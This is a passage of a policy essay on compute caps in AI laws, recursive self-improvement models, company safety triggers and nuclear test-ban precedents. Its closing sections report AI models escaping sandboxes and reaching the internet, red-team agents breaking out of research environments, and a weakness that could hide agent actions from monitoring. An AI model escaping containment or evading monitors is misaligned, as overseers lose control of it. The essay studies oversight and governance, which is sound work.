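Only the Californian law clearly adds together the compute of successive training runs. A model first trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP with its twentieth further run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer would then have to publish safety information and report incidents, but it could continue training. If it trains the model further, it may have to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version.

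The EU test decides when a company that changes somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties for the change. The threshold is a third of the model's training compute, which for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is 10^24 FLOP, ten times what MIRI would allow in one run. The test is worded for a single modification. If eight companies modified a model in turn, each using just under a third of the compute of the version it received, total compute would rise about tenfold ((4/3)^8 ≈ 10), and none of them would count as a provider. Measuring every change against the first version would prevent this. When the original provider makes the changes, the EU treats the result as the same model and the provider's duties continue.

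S. 2938 would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to give their code, training data and weights to a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, deploying a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Under the text on Congress.wiki, anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system counts as a developer. That could cover a company that uses very little compute to give an old model a new ability, which a FLOP count would miss, but it again makes the rule depend on a vague word, "substantially".

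The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the strictest rule on paper. If press accounts of its wording are right, nobody could make even one small update to a covered system during the pause, so officials would not need to add up the effects of small updates. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the ban on superintelligence Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 is permanent. The pause, however, ends once the new department has its rules in place, and small updates would then matter again. The summary by Sanders and Casar would have the department monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and would punish attempts to "circumvent" the rules. That might catch a developer who deliberately split up a run, though a prosecutor would probably have to prove intent.

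### Three remedies

Drafters could fix the gap in the MIRI draft with one sentence that applies the cap to all training of a model and its descendants since the agreement began. This would add little work for developers because they already know how much compute they use, although they would have to report small runs too.

Harmless upkeep would use up the allowance. A company that spent 10^20 FLOP a day keeping a chatbot up to date would reach 10^23 in under three years, even if the chatbot never became more capable. A cap of 10^23 in any 12 months would solve that, but it would let a developer reach 10^24 in ten years. A count can also miss what a model gains from other models. If a strong model writes the practice problems used to train a weaker one, the weaker model gains ability that its own compute total doesn't reflect. No count of training compute includes the ability a model gains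 from notes or tools.

Retesting on a fixed schedule would detect gains from any source. METR needs one to two weeks for each model, so testing every three months would take four to eight weeks a year for every model a company still offers. Anthropic chose a six-month interval in 2024 to leave time for thorough tests, but that might be too long. Patel guessed that people who join Sutskever's company are probably productive within six months, so a system that learned as fast could go from beginner to productive worker between two tests.

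Regulators could also test the system as customers use it, with its accumulated notes, its tools, its largest computing budget and other copies of itself. This is the most realistic test but also the hardest to arrange, because the notes may contain a hospital's or a bank's confidential information, there may be thousands of different set-ups, and a customer can add a new tool the day after the test.

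For a system like Sutskever's, it would make more sense to test how fast it learns. Testers could give fresh copies an unfamiliar job, let them work for a month and measure how much they improved. If the law restricted any system that needs fewer than a set number of hours of practice to reach a professional's standard, it could stop such a system before release, when a test of existing skills would show only a beginner's ability. But a test of learning takes about as long as the learning does, and improvement over a month may not predict improvement over a year.

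None of these remedies limits how much computing power people use to run a model. Aguirre's proposed limit on a system's operations per second would, if it counted copies working together as one system. Sutskever said a cap on the power of the strongest systems would help, but that he wasn't sure how to impose one.

### Measuring whether the gains use up the margin

Researchers could test whether a chain of small runs works as well as one big run. They would start with two copies of the same small model, then give one a single run of 10^21 FLOP and the other twenty successive runs of 5 × 10^19 FLOP, each on new material. Sixteen H100s could do either in under a day. If the two copies ended up equally capable, a cap on the size of each run would be nearly useless. If the second copy was less capable because it forgot earlier material, the cap would be of some use until someone found a way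 to prevent forgetting. The result might not hold at a thousand times the scale, so researchers would have to repeat the test at a few sizes to see the trend.

To measure gains from notes and tools, a regulator could keep a model's weights fixed from release day and retest it a year later with the best software then available. The worked example allows one doubling for abilities that testers fail to draw out. If the gain over the year were smaller than one doubling, the allowance would need to be somewhat larger to cover both that gain and what testers miss. A gain of three doublings would use up almost all of the margin.

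Measuring the gain from written memory takes a longer experiment, because the gain may depend on how long the system has been working. Testers could put two groups of identical copies on the same months-long projects and wipe one group's notes every evening. If the other group's advantage levelled off after a few weeks, a regulator could treat memory as a one-off gain and add it to the margin. If the advantage kept growing, no fixed margin would be enough, and the trigger would have to fall each month a system stayed in service.

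They should also test the gains together. Two improvements that each double the horizon might quadruple it when combined, or only double it if they fix the same weakness. Adding up separate results could therefore make the margin too large or too small.

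## Automated AI research as a point of no return

The worked example gave a regulator about 14 months between the trigger and the line, assuming time horizons keep doubling every four months. If AI systems took over AI research, the doubling time could shrink and nobody could count on those 14 months. Several proposals therefore measure their margin from the moment AI can do AI research, on the view that superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to step in.

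Scher and colleagues want their treaty to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for that automation range from 2028 to 2033. Anthropic's remaining duty to delay development applies to models that could automate AI research, an ability also on the American bill's list. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU AI Act also single out this ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate the whole research process, and in *Automating AI Research* (2026) he calls that step a "Rubicon" into a future that is almost impossible to forecast.

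### How research could speed itself up

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and software does all the research. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. One more doubling of efficiency then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. But the software doing the work is now twice as efficient, so the same chips supply twice the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes

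2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes 11% less time. If the first doubling takes four months, the next two take 3.6 and 3.2 months, and the total never exceeds 37 months, however many doublings there are. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and progress slows unless people add chips or staff.

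No real technology doubles infinitely many times in three years, so the model must fail before the series ends. The interesting question is how much the software must improve before research runs much faster than today.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Series ends after | Efficiency gain needed for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | Never | Pace only falls |
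| 1.2 | 89% | 37 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 79% | 19 months | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 72% | 14 months | 130-fold |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 9.5 doublings of software efficiency. At an *r* of 1.2, research would reach ten times its present pace only if software could improve by roughly twice that many further doublings. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

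Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off this kind of runaway progress in software alone. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, turned the argument into a simulation that also holds compute fixed. Besides *r*, the simulation uses three inputs that the simple model leaves out: the initial speed-up when automated researchers start work, the distance to the limits of software, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

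In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and 18 others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They cite estimates of *r* from three subfields of AI research, with central values between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Dong's summary for a Chinese news site. They calculate that if research were fully automated and such returns held up, the pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take five weeks. The simple model gives almost the same answer with an *r* of 1.5, since the pace reaches tenfold after 90% of the series, or about 17 months. This agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because both calculations assume that an *r* measured while people did the research would still apply as software gets a thousand times better.

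### What could hold the loop back

The September paper points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI, and that copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions. If labour were all that mattered, a thousandfold larger workforce would cut the first doubling from four months to about three hours. Nobody expects a speedup that large, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that never became products.

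It is unclear how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first, labour can replace compute, so large numbers of automated researchers would keep progress going. The second accounts for the growing size of the largest experiments and finds that labour can't replace compute, so a shortage of chips would hold progress back. Data on four companies over ten years are probably not enough to decide between the models.

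The loop could also stall at the parts of AI development that AI is bad at improving. Suppose training has two stages, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. If that stage accounts for 90% of the cost, even an infinite improvement cuts the total cost by at most a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress feeds on itself for a while and then stops. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of network.

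A cap on training runs might also stall the loop. Better algorithms have helped most at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm stops helping once it needs a larger run than anyone can afford. In that case, even a brilliant automated researcher's ideas would soon stop helping under MIRI's ceiling. But developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were doing large runs. A cap would give them more reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

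A cap would also break a financial feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this loop and the software loop within AI research can together produce explosive growth even if neither could alone. Chip controls cut the financial loop almost completely but leave the software loop mostly intact, which is a good reason for Scher and colleagues to want limits on research as well.

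A better model speeds up research only after it has been trained, tested and put to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accounts for this delay and finds that it limits how fast the self-improvement loop can run, whatever the research effort. If each gain eventually leads to a further gain 1.2 times as large, and each cycle takes six months, the extra progress can double at most once every 23 months. With a three-month cycle, it could double every 11 months. A rule setting a minimum time between a model and the successor it helped to build would therefore slow the loop directly, and inspectors could enforce it by checking dates.

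### Whether the loop is already running

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, estimated how strong the loop is now. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks on which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Under that assumption, each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

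The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is so far too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

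This conclusion depends heavily on the threefold figure, which comes from a study of pre-training. The higher estimates of efficiency gains from the discussion of compute ceilings change the threshold:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r*, if research effort triples each year | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9% |
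| 10-fold (Epoch AI's higher figure) | 2.1 | 7% |

If software efficiency is rising sixfold or tenfold a year, the reported 9% is at or above the threshold. Other corrections lower the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. By one estimate, pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. If companies spend their money efficiently, a fourfold gain in that third multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is 3% a point. That is less than half of the lowest threshold in the table, so on balance their conclusion looks right as a description of the past two years.

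It is less reassuring about the present, because an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be about 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 19%.

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were doing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This figure calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if it is right, the speed-up is not large. If the automated part took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require automating 50% of the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90%. An S-shaped curve through the two published figures would pass 50% around the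 start of October and 90% around the turn of the year, but two points are far too few to trust a curve, and the remaining work is presumably the hardest to automate.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Its agents often fail at longer research tasks when they work alone, which is consistent with the announcement because people direct the intern. But only the work agents do alone is evidence of whether AI could do AI research without people.

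Judgement may be harder to automate than tasks. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with those of its own researchers, and Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Making individual decisions well is still far from running a research programme.

Naam thinks the slow growth of agents' abilities inside OpenAI shows that no explosion is under way. Cunningham and colleagues suggest how he and the companies could both be right. AI might rapidly get better at the narrow skill of optimising algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, while its other abilities improve at their usual pace. The loop needs only the narrow skill, so AI research could run away without producing superintelligence by the strict definition, at least at first. But an automated researcher might also discover a method that lets models learn new jobs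 quickly while in use, and the gains would then spread to other abilities.

The September paper gives more weight to the danger. Its authors include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed in a personal capacity and whose employers supplied some of the main evidence. They have unusual knowledge but also an interest in people believing their products are powerful, although few companies would advertise by asking governments to limit the pace of progress. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper accepts that hardware limits, diminishing returns and work that is hard to automate could prevent an intelligence explosion.

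### How companies define the threshold

AI companies have written thresholds for research ability into their safety policies, and some of these compare the model with a person or team. Anthropic's threshold, set in October 2024, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's, from early 2025, was the ability to replace any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost. OpenAI's "High" threshold, from April 2025, was the ability to help as much as giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

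The other kind measures the pace of progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy set a higher threshold at a year in which effective compute grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. It put the average at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Google DeepMind also gave a doubling of the pace as an example. OpenAI's "Critical" level was either an agent better than any human research scientist, or an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

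If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, doubling the overall pace to a thousandfold gain a year would require software to improve about 250-fold a year, against a central estimate of sixfold now. That is three times as many doublings a year. METR's November estimate, that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, is therefore weaker evidence of a doubled overall pace than it first appears. It also uses a different baseline and covers only the tasks where AI does best. It is still close enough that a company should be able to explain why it hasn't crossed the threshold.

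Using the pace of research as a trigger has a serious drawback. In the simple model, half of the series' total time has passed by the time research runs twice as fast as at the start, and four-fifths has passed by the time it runs five times as fast.

| *r* | Months left when the pace has doubled | Months left when it is fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 3 |

The worked example allowed up to three months between tests and two for officials to respond. Those five months fit within every figure in the middle column but only the top figure in the last column. OpenAI's threshold also requires the fivefold pace to last for several months, which by itself could use up the remaining time. The threshold would therefore be a poor warning of an explosion, though it would work as a description.

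Comparing a model with a person gives earlier warning than measuring the pace of progress, because a system could do an entry-level researcher's job before that pace had changed much. But the comparison is vague, since entry-level researchers differ and a model might do nine-tenths of the job and fail at the rest. Testers could make it more exact by giving the model a fixed sample of tasks that new employees have completed and setting the pass mark in advance.

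### Dangerous to run, or too widespread to monitor

Automated AI research is one way a ban on superintelligence could become unenforceable. Another is that somebody finishes training a model that is dangerous merely to run. Limits on training would then come too late, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

A model with 100 billion weights, each stored in one byte, would fit on two H100 chips. A copy writing 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 operations a second, and 16 H100s at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16, enough in theory for 1,600 copies at once. Chips running large models spend much of their time waiting for memory, so suppose the real number is 160. Working round the clock, those copies would put in as many hours as 670 full-time employees. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared, a limit that makes sense for training but would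 be far too loose for a stolen model of this kind.

The trigger therefore has to come before the training run that could produce such a model, unless the company can guarantee that nobody will steal the model file for as long as it exists.

Chips could also spread until no one can track them. Inspectors may be able to find AI chips now because a few companies make them and frontier training needs thousands. Scher and colleagues warn that each year of delay makes it more likely that chips will spread, more suppliers will appear, and feedback loops will start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, inspectors would have about 11 times as much to locate if an agreement began two years from now.

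Better methods reduce the hardware needed to build dangerous AI, so inspectors have to find smaller clusters. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip within 15 months instead of two and a half years. A government relying on inspections would therefore lose them soonest when it most needed them. Published methods are even harder to contain, because a research ban can stop new papers but can't undo what people learned from earlier ones.

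None of these points has to coincide with automated research, and nobody knows which will come first. A margin measured from the wrong point could provide no protection. For example, if a model that is dangerous to run can appear while people still do most of the research, a trigger based on research ability would not prevent it.

### Whether this threshold is any sharper

The start of a self-sustaining loop seems at first much better defined than superintelligence. An *r* of 1 divides growth that speeds up from growth that dies away, as a *k* of 1 does in a reactor. Burtsev uses a similar number, which measures how strongly a gain in research ability reproduces itself over a development cycle, and calls a loop above 1 supercritical.

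Nobody would notice when *r* crosses 1, however. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about two days longer with an *r* of 0.98 and about two days less with an *r* of 1.02. After ten doublings, more than three years later, the doubling time with an *r* of 1.02 would have fallen by only about 13%. In Burtsev's model, too, a loop can become supercritical well before progress looks any faster. Progress can also be very fast without a supercritical loop if companies buy more chips and hire more people, so a graph of benchmark scores can't show whether fast progress comes from a supercritical loop.

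Full automation isn't a reliable sign either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow even when AI does all the research, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI improves. An explosion could also begin earlier, while people still do part of the work.

Companies could also cross the threshold together, even if none would cross it alone. Suppose two companies each have a loop with a strength of 0.7, and each also benefits from the other's discoveries with a strength of 0.4. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but the two together would, with a combined strength of 1.1. Discoveries spread between companies through published papers, rented models and staff who change employers, so a regulator who tested each company separately might find every one below the threshold even when together they are above it.

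The change is therefore about as gradual as the approach to superintelligence, and a developer could still say that 1% more automation makes no difference. But the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than vague wording, because the strength of the loop has a definite value even if no one has measured it. Lawmakers would be in the same position as fisheries scientists with a poor survey, so a safety margin makes sense.

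The companies' records contain much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is rising, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running their own models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Those figures would mostly establish *r*, and therefore which row of the table applies. According to InfoCom, the September paper proposes making similar reports compulsory and placing auditors inside the companies.

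The effect of better AI on research is harder to measure. A company could give some teams a new model, leave others with the old one, and compare what they achieved over a few months. To see how much experiments limit the pace of research, it could give teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. A regulator could collect their answers within a week, though the answers would be guesses.

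Burtsev would estimate the loop's strength by tracking gains over successive development cycles. This requires at least two completed cycles, and research would continue in the meantime. With six-month cycles, a regulator who waited for the estimate would need at least a year of margin, plus more for test error and the time to respond.

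## Whether governments and companies would keep to a margin

A margin doesn't protect anyone if the governments and companies bound by it work right up to its edge, dispute the measurements, or withdraw when complying becomes burdensome. Governments have been bound by numerical limits on dangerous technology before, and AI companies now have a short record with triggers they set for themselves.

### The 150-kiloton limit

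The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from indirect measurements, as a regulator of AI would.

Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, says in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that negotiators wrote the treaty in about five weeks. They left the yield limit to the two leaders. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet participant's recollection, adds that the finished text had a blank space for the limit, and that Soviet agencies wanted room for one or two explosions of over a megaton. On the American side, the head of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100, and the Secretary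 of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from abroad, so van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that 150 probably won because it interfered least with American weapons work.

The limit did not take effect until 1976, and both countries used the delay. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. The American ones included prototypes of next-generation warheads. An AI ban that started two years after signature would give developers the same reason to hurry.

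In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft told officials that once the limit applied, the United States would test at design yields up to the full 150 kilotons. A bomb designed for 150 kilotons sometimes produces more, so the two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The understanding, reprinted in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, doesn't define "slight", and Scowcroft instructed the American ambassador not to commit to a size.

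So the treaty had no margin between what a country planned and what it could legally do. Instead, it excused small overshoots, which was reasonable because a 160-kiloton test is hardly worse than a 150-kiloton one. Excusing overshoots would be a poor substitute for a margin if an overshoot produced a superintelligence.

### How a cautious correction led to charges of cheating

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground nuclear test from the size of its tremor, using a formula based on past explosions of known yield. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the shock. The cold, old rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits shock well, so the same bomb causes a larger tremor there and the formula overestimates its yield. The formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test held in 1965 in Alaska, where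 the rock also transmits shock well.

The estimates also had random error. Analysts described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately. The centre's scientific panel accepted in 1977 that it needed to correct for geology, but adopted only about half the correction the data supported, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

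The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made the best case for the charge that the Soviet Union had tested above the 150-kiloton limit. It argued that the 1977 correction had roughly halved the estimates for political reasons, and that tests at the same site then nearly doubled in size. That comparison doesn't depend on the correction. If the later tests were legal, the earlier ones must have been under 75 kilotons, and the foundation did not believe that the Soviet Union had stayed at half the limit for almost three years.

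The two accounts are more compatible than either implies. The correction works on a logarithmic scale, so if half of it halved the estimates, all of it would have cut them to a quarter. The full correction would then have put the later tests, which the foundation estimated at 300 kilotons, at about 150. A country that had just finished a burst of large tests may not have needed more straight away, which could explain the earlier restraint.

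Other evidence also suggests that the Soviet Union kept to the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over it. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) blamed the charges of cheating on a failure to account for geology. These judgements are not all independent, since van der Vink directed the congressional study and Paine worked for a group that favoured a test ban. But a team at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had little reason to favour the Soviet Union, also found the tests consistent with the limit. Ifft says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet established whether the Soviets ever exceeded it.

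Random measurement error was little help to a country that wanted to cheat. A 200-kiloton test would have been measured at 150 kilotons or less about one time in five, but the average of ten such tests would have been within about a quarter of 200. An error in the correction for geology shifted every reading the same way, so more tests would not have exposed it. The elicitation gap in AI testing is also a consistent error that more tests would not expose.

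The panel's mistake is also easy to repeat. It put a safety margin into its measurement, and politicians treated the inflated result as a finding. A government would start the same dispute if it added an allowance for hidden ability to a rival's test score and announced the total as a violation. The published score should be the testers' best estimate, and the allowance should be in the trigger, where both sides have agreed to it.

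### The joint experiments

The treaty already called for each country to give the other the true yields of two past tests for each distinct area of its test sites, which would have determined the correction. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Senate held off partly because it doubted the measurements.

Ronald Reagan proposed a more direct method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. In 1988 Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans monitored one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The cable readings in Nevada were 155 to 163 kilotons, which apparently showed an American violation, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 from far away. American officials said that the test was within the limit, and the cable readings were compatible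 with that because the method was accurate only to within about 30%.

New protocols in June 1990 allowed cable measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspections for those above 35. The Senate consented unanimously that September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. By then it hardly mattered, because the last Soviet test had taken place in October. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the joint experiments. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that officials who opposed a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one, and that well-calibrated seismology would have worked as well as cables.

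It is encouraging for AI that both countries apparently stayed near a limit with no physical significance for 14 years before they ratified it. But the limit restricted them little, since they had tested their big warheads first. It is discouraging that a dispute that a few calibration tests could have narrowed lasted more than a decade.

### A margin measured in months

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers used a margin measured in time. Its limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other governments could react if it tried to produce that much. Before the deal, American officials estimated this "breakout time" at two to three months.

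Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, against about 90% for a weapon, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched compound, and run 5,060 centrifuges of an early type. Physicists measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A bomb's worth of uranium, about 28 kilograms at 90%, takes roughly 5,400 units to make from natural uranium if the waste is still 0.3% fissile isotope. Starting from the permitted stockpile would have saved about 950 units, leaving 4,450. Each centrifuge supplied about 0.9 units a year, or 4,550 for all of them, so enriching enough uranium for a bomb would have taken just under a year.

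The drafters could hold the margin steady because they controlled both the starting point and the speed. In the worked example for AI, the trigger fixes only the starting point. A cap on chips or on yearly growth would be similar to counting centrifuges, but nobody can count improvements in algorithms.

Iran largely kept to the limits while it was getting sanctions relief in return. It slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and sent the excess abroad. In May 2018 the United States withdrew and restored sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another year and then broke them in announced steps, enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. In early 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

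The margin worked technically, because inspectors saw each step and governments had years to respond. But the time a margin provides is useful only to the extent that people can agree on how to use it. Governments spent much of those years on talks that failed, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested how uncertainty about a danger affects cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put people in groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips. The first ten chips a person contributed cost 10 cents each, and the rest cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Members could propose targets and make pledges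 beforehand, but neither was binding.

When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, about eight in ten groups reached it. Not knowing the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups contributed so little that the loss was almost certain.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone is contributing 15 chips, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. The player also gets a 5-cent return, so a chip that costs €1 is worth only 20 cents to that player. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group should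 want it, but no individual has a reason to pay for it.

Their 2014 experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, varied the width of the range. If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying for oneself only if

0.05 + 15/*w* ≥ 1,

which means that *w* can be at most about 16. A range of 145 to 155 passes and one of 140 to 160 fails. Behaviour changed markedly on either side of the dividing line, with groups often avoiding the loss when uncertainty was small and almost always suffering it when uncertainty was large. Somewhat better knowledge of the danger may therefore achieve nothing until it is good enough.

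These were games for small sums, and governments deal with each other for decades, which gives them more ways to reward and punish. But all the players accepted that the threshold existed and that the loss would hit everyone equally. AI developers don't agree on either point, and someone who thinks the line lies somewhere within the next ten doublings faces a far wider range of possible thresholds than any of these groups did.

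### What AI companies did at their own triggers

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the looser policy that replaced it as avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Quinn advised the self-torturer to commit in advance, as Anthropic had, but the self-torturer had no competitors. An executive explained Anthropic's change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead", which puts the company in the position of the player who pays €1 to gain 20 cents.

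OpenAI kept its triggers, but they did not require it to stop. In February it began treating the model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking ability as a precaution. This is a kind of margin, because safeguards start before anyone has proved they are necessary. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, did the same at the next level, announcing that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability in its unreleased model Astra.

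On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted its strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake.

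The two days are less damning than they sound, because OpenAI had spent several weeks on the safeguards. Its framework calls for stronger protection at "Critical", and OpenAI says it provided this. Astra is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would obey a trigger that required it to stop.

OpenAI did stop training twice, more because of accidents than test scores. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra. The pause covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release and lasted two weeks, while the largest planned run was delayed until 28 August.

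The second began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The company announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

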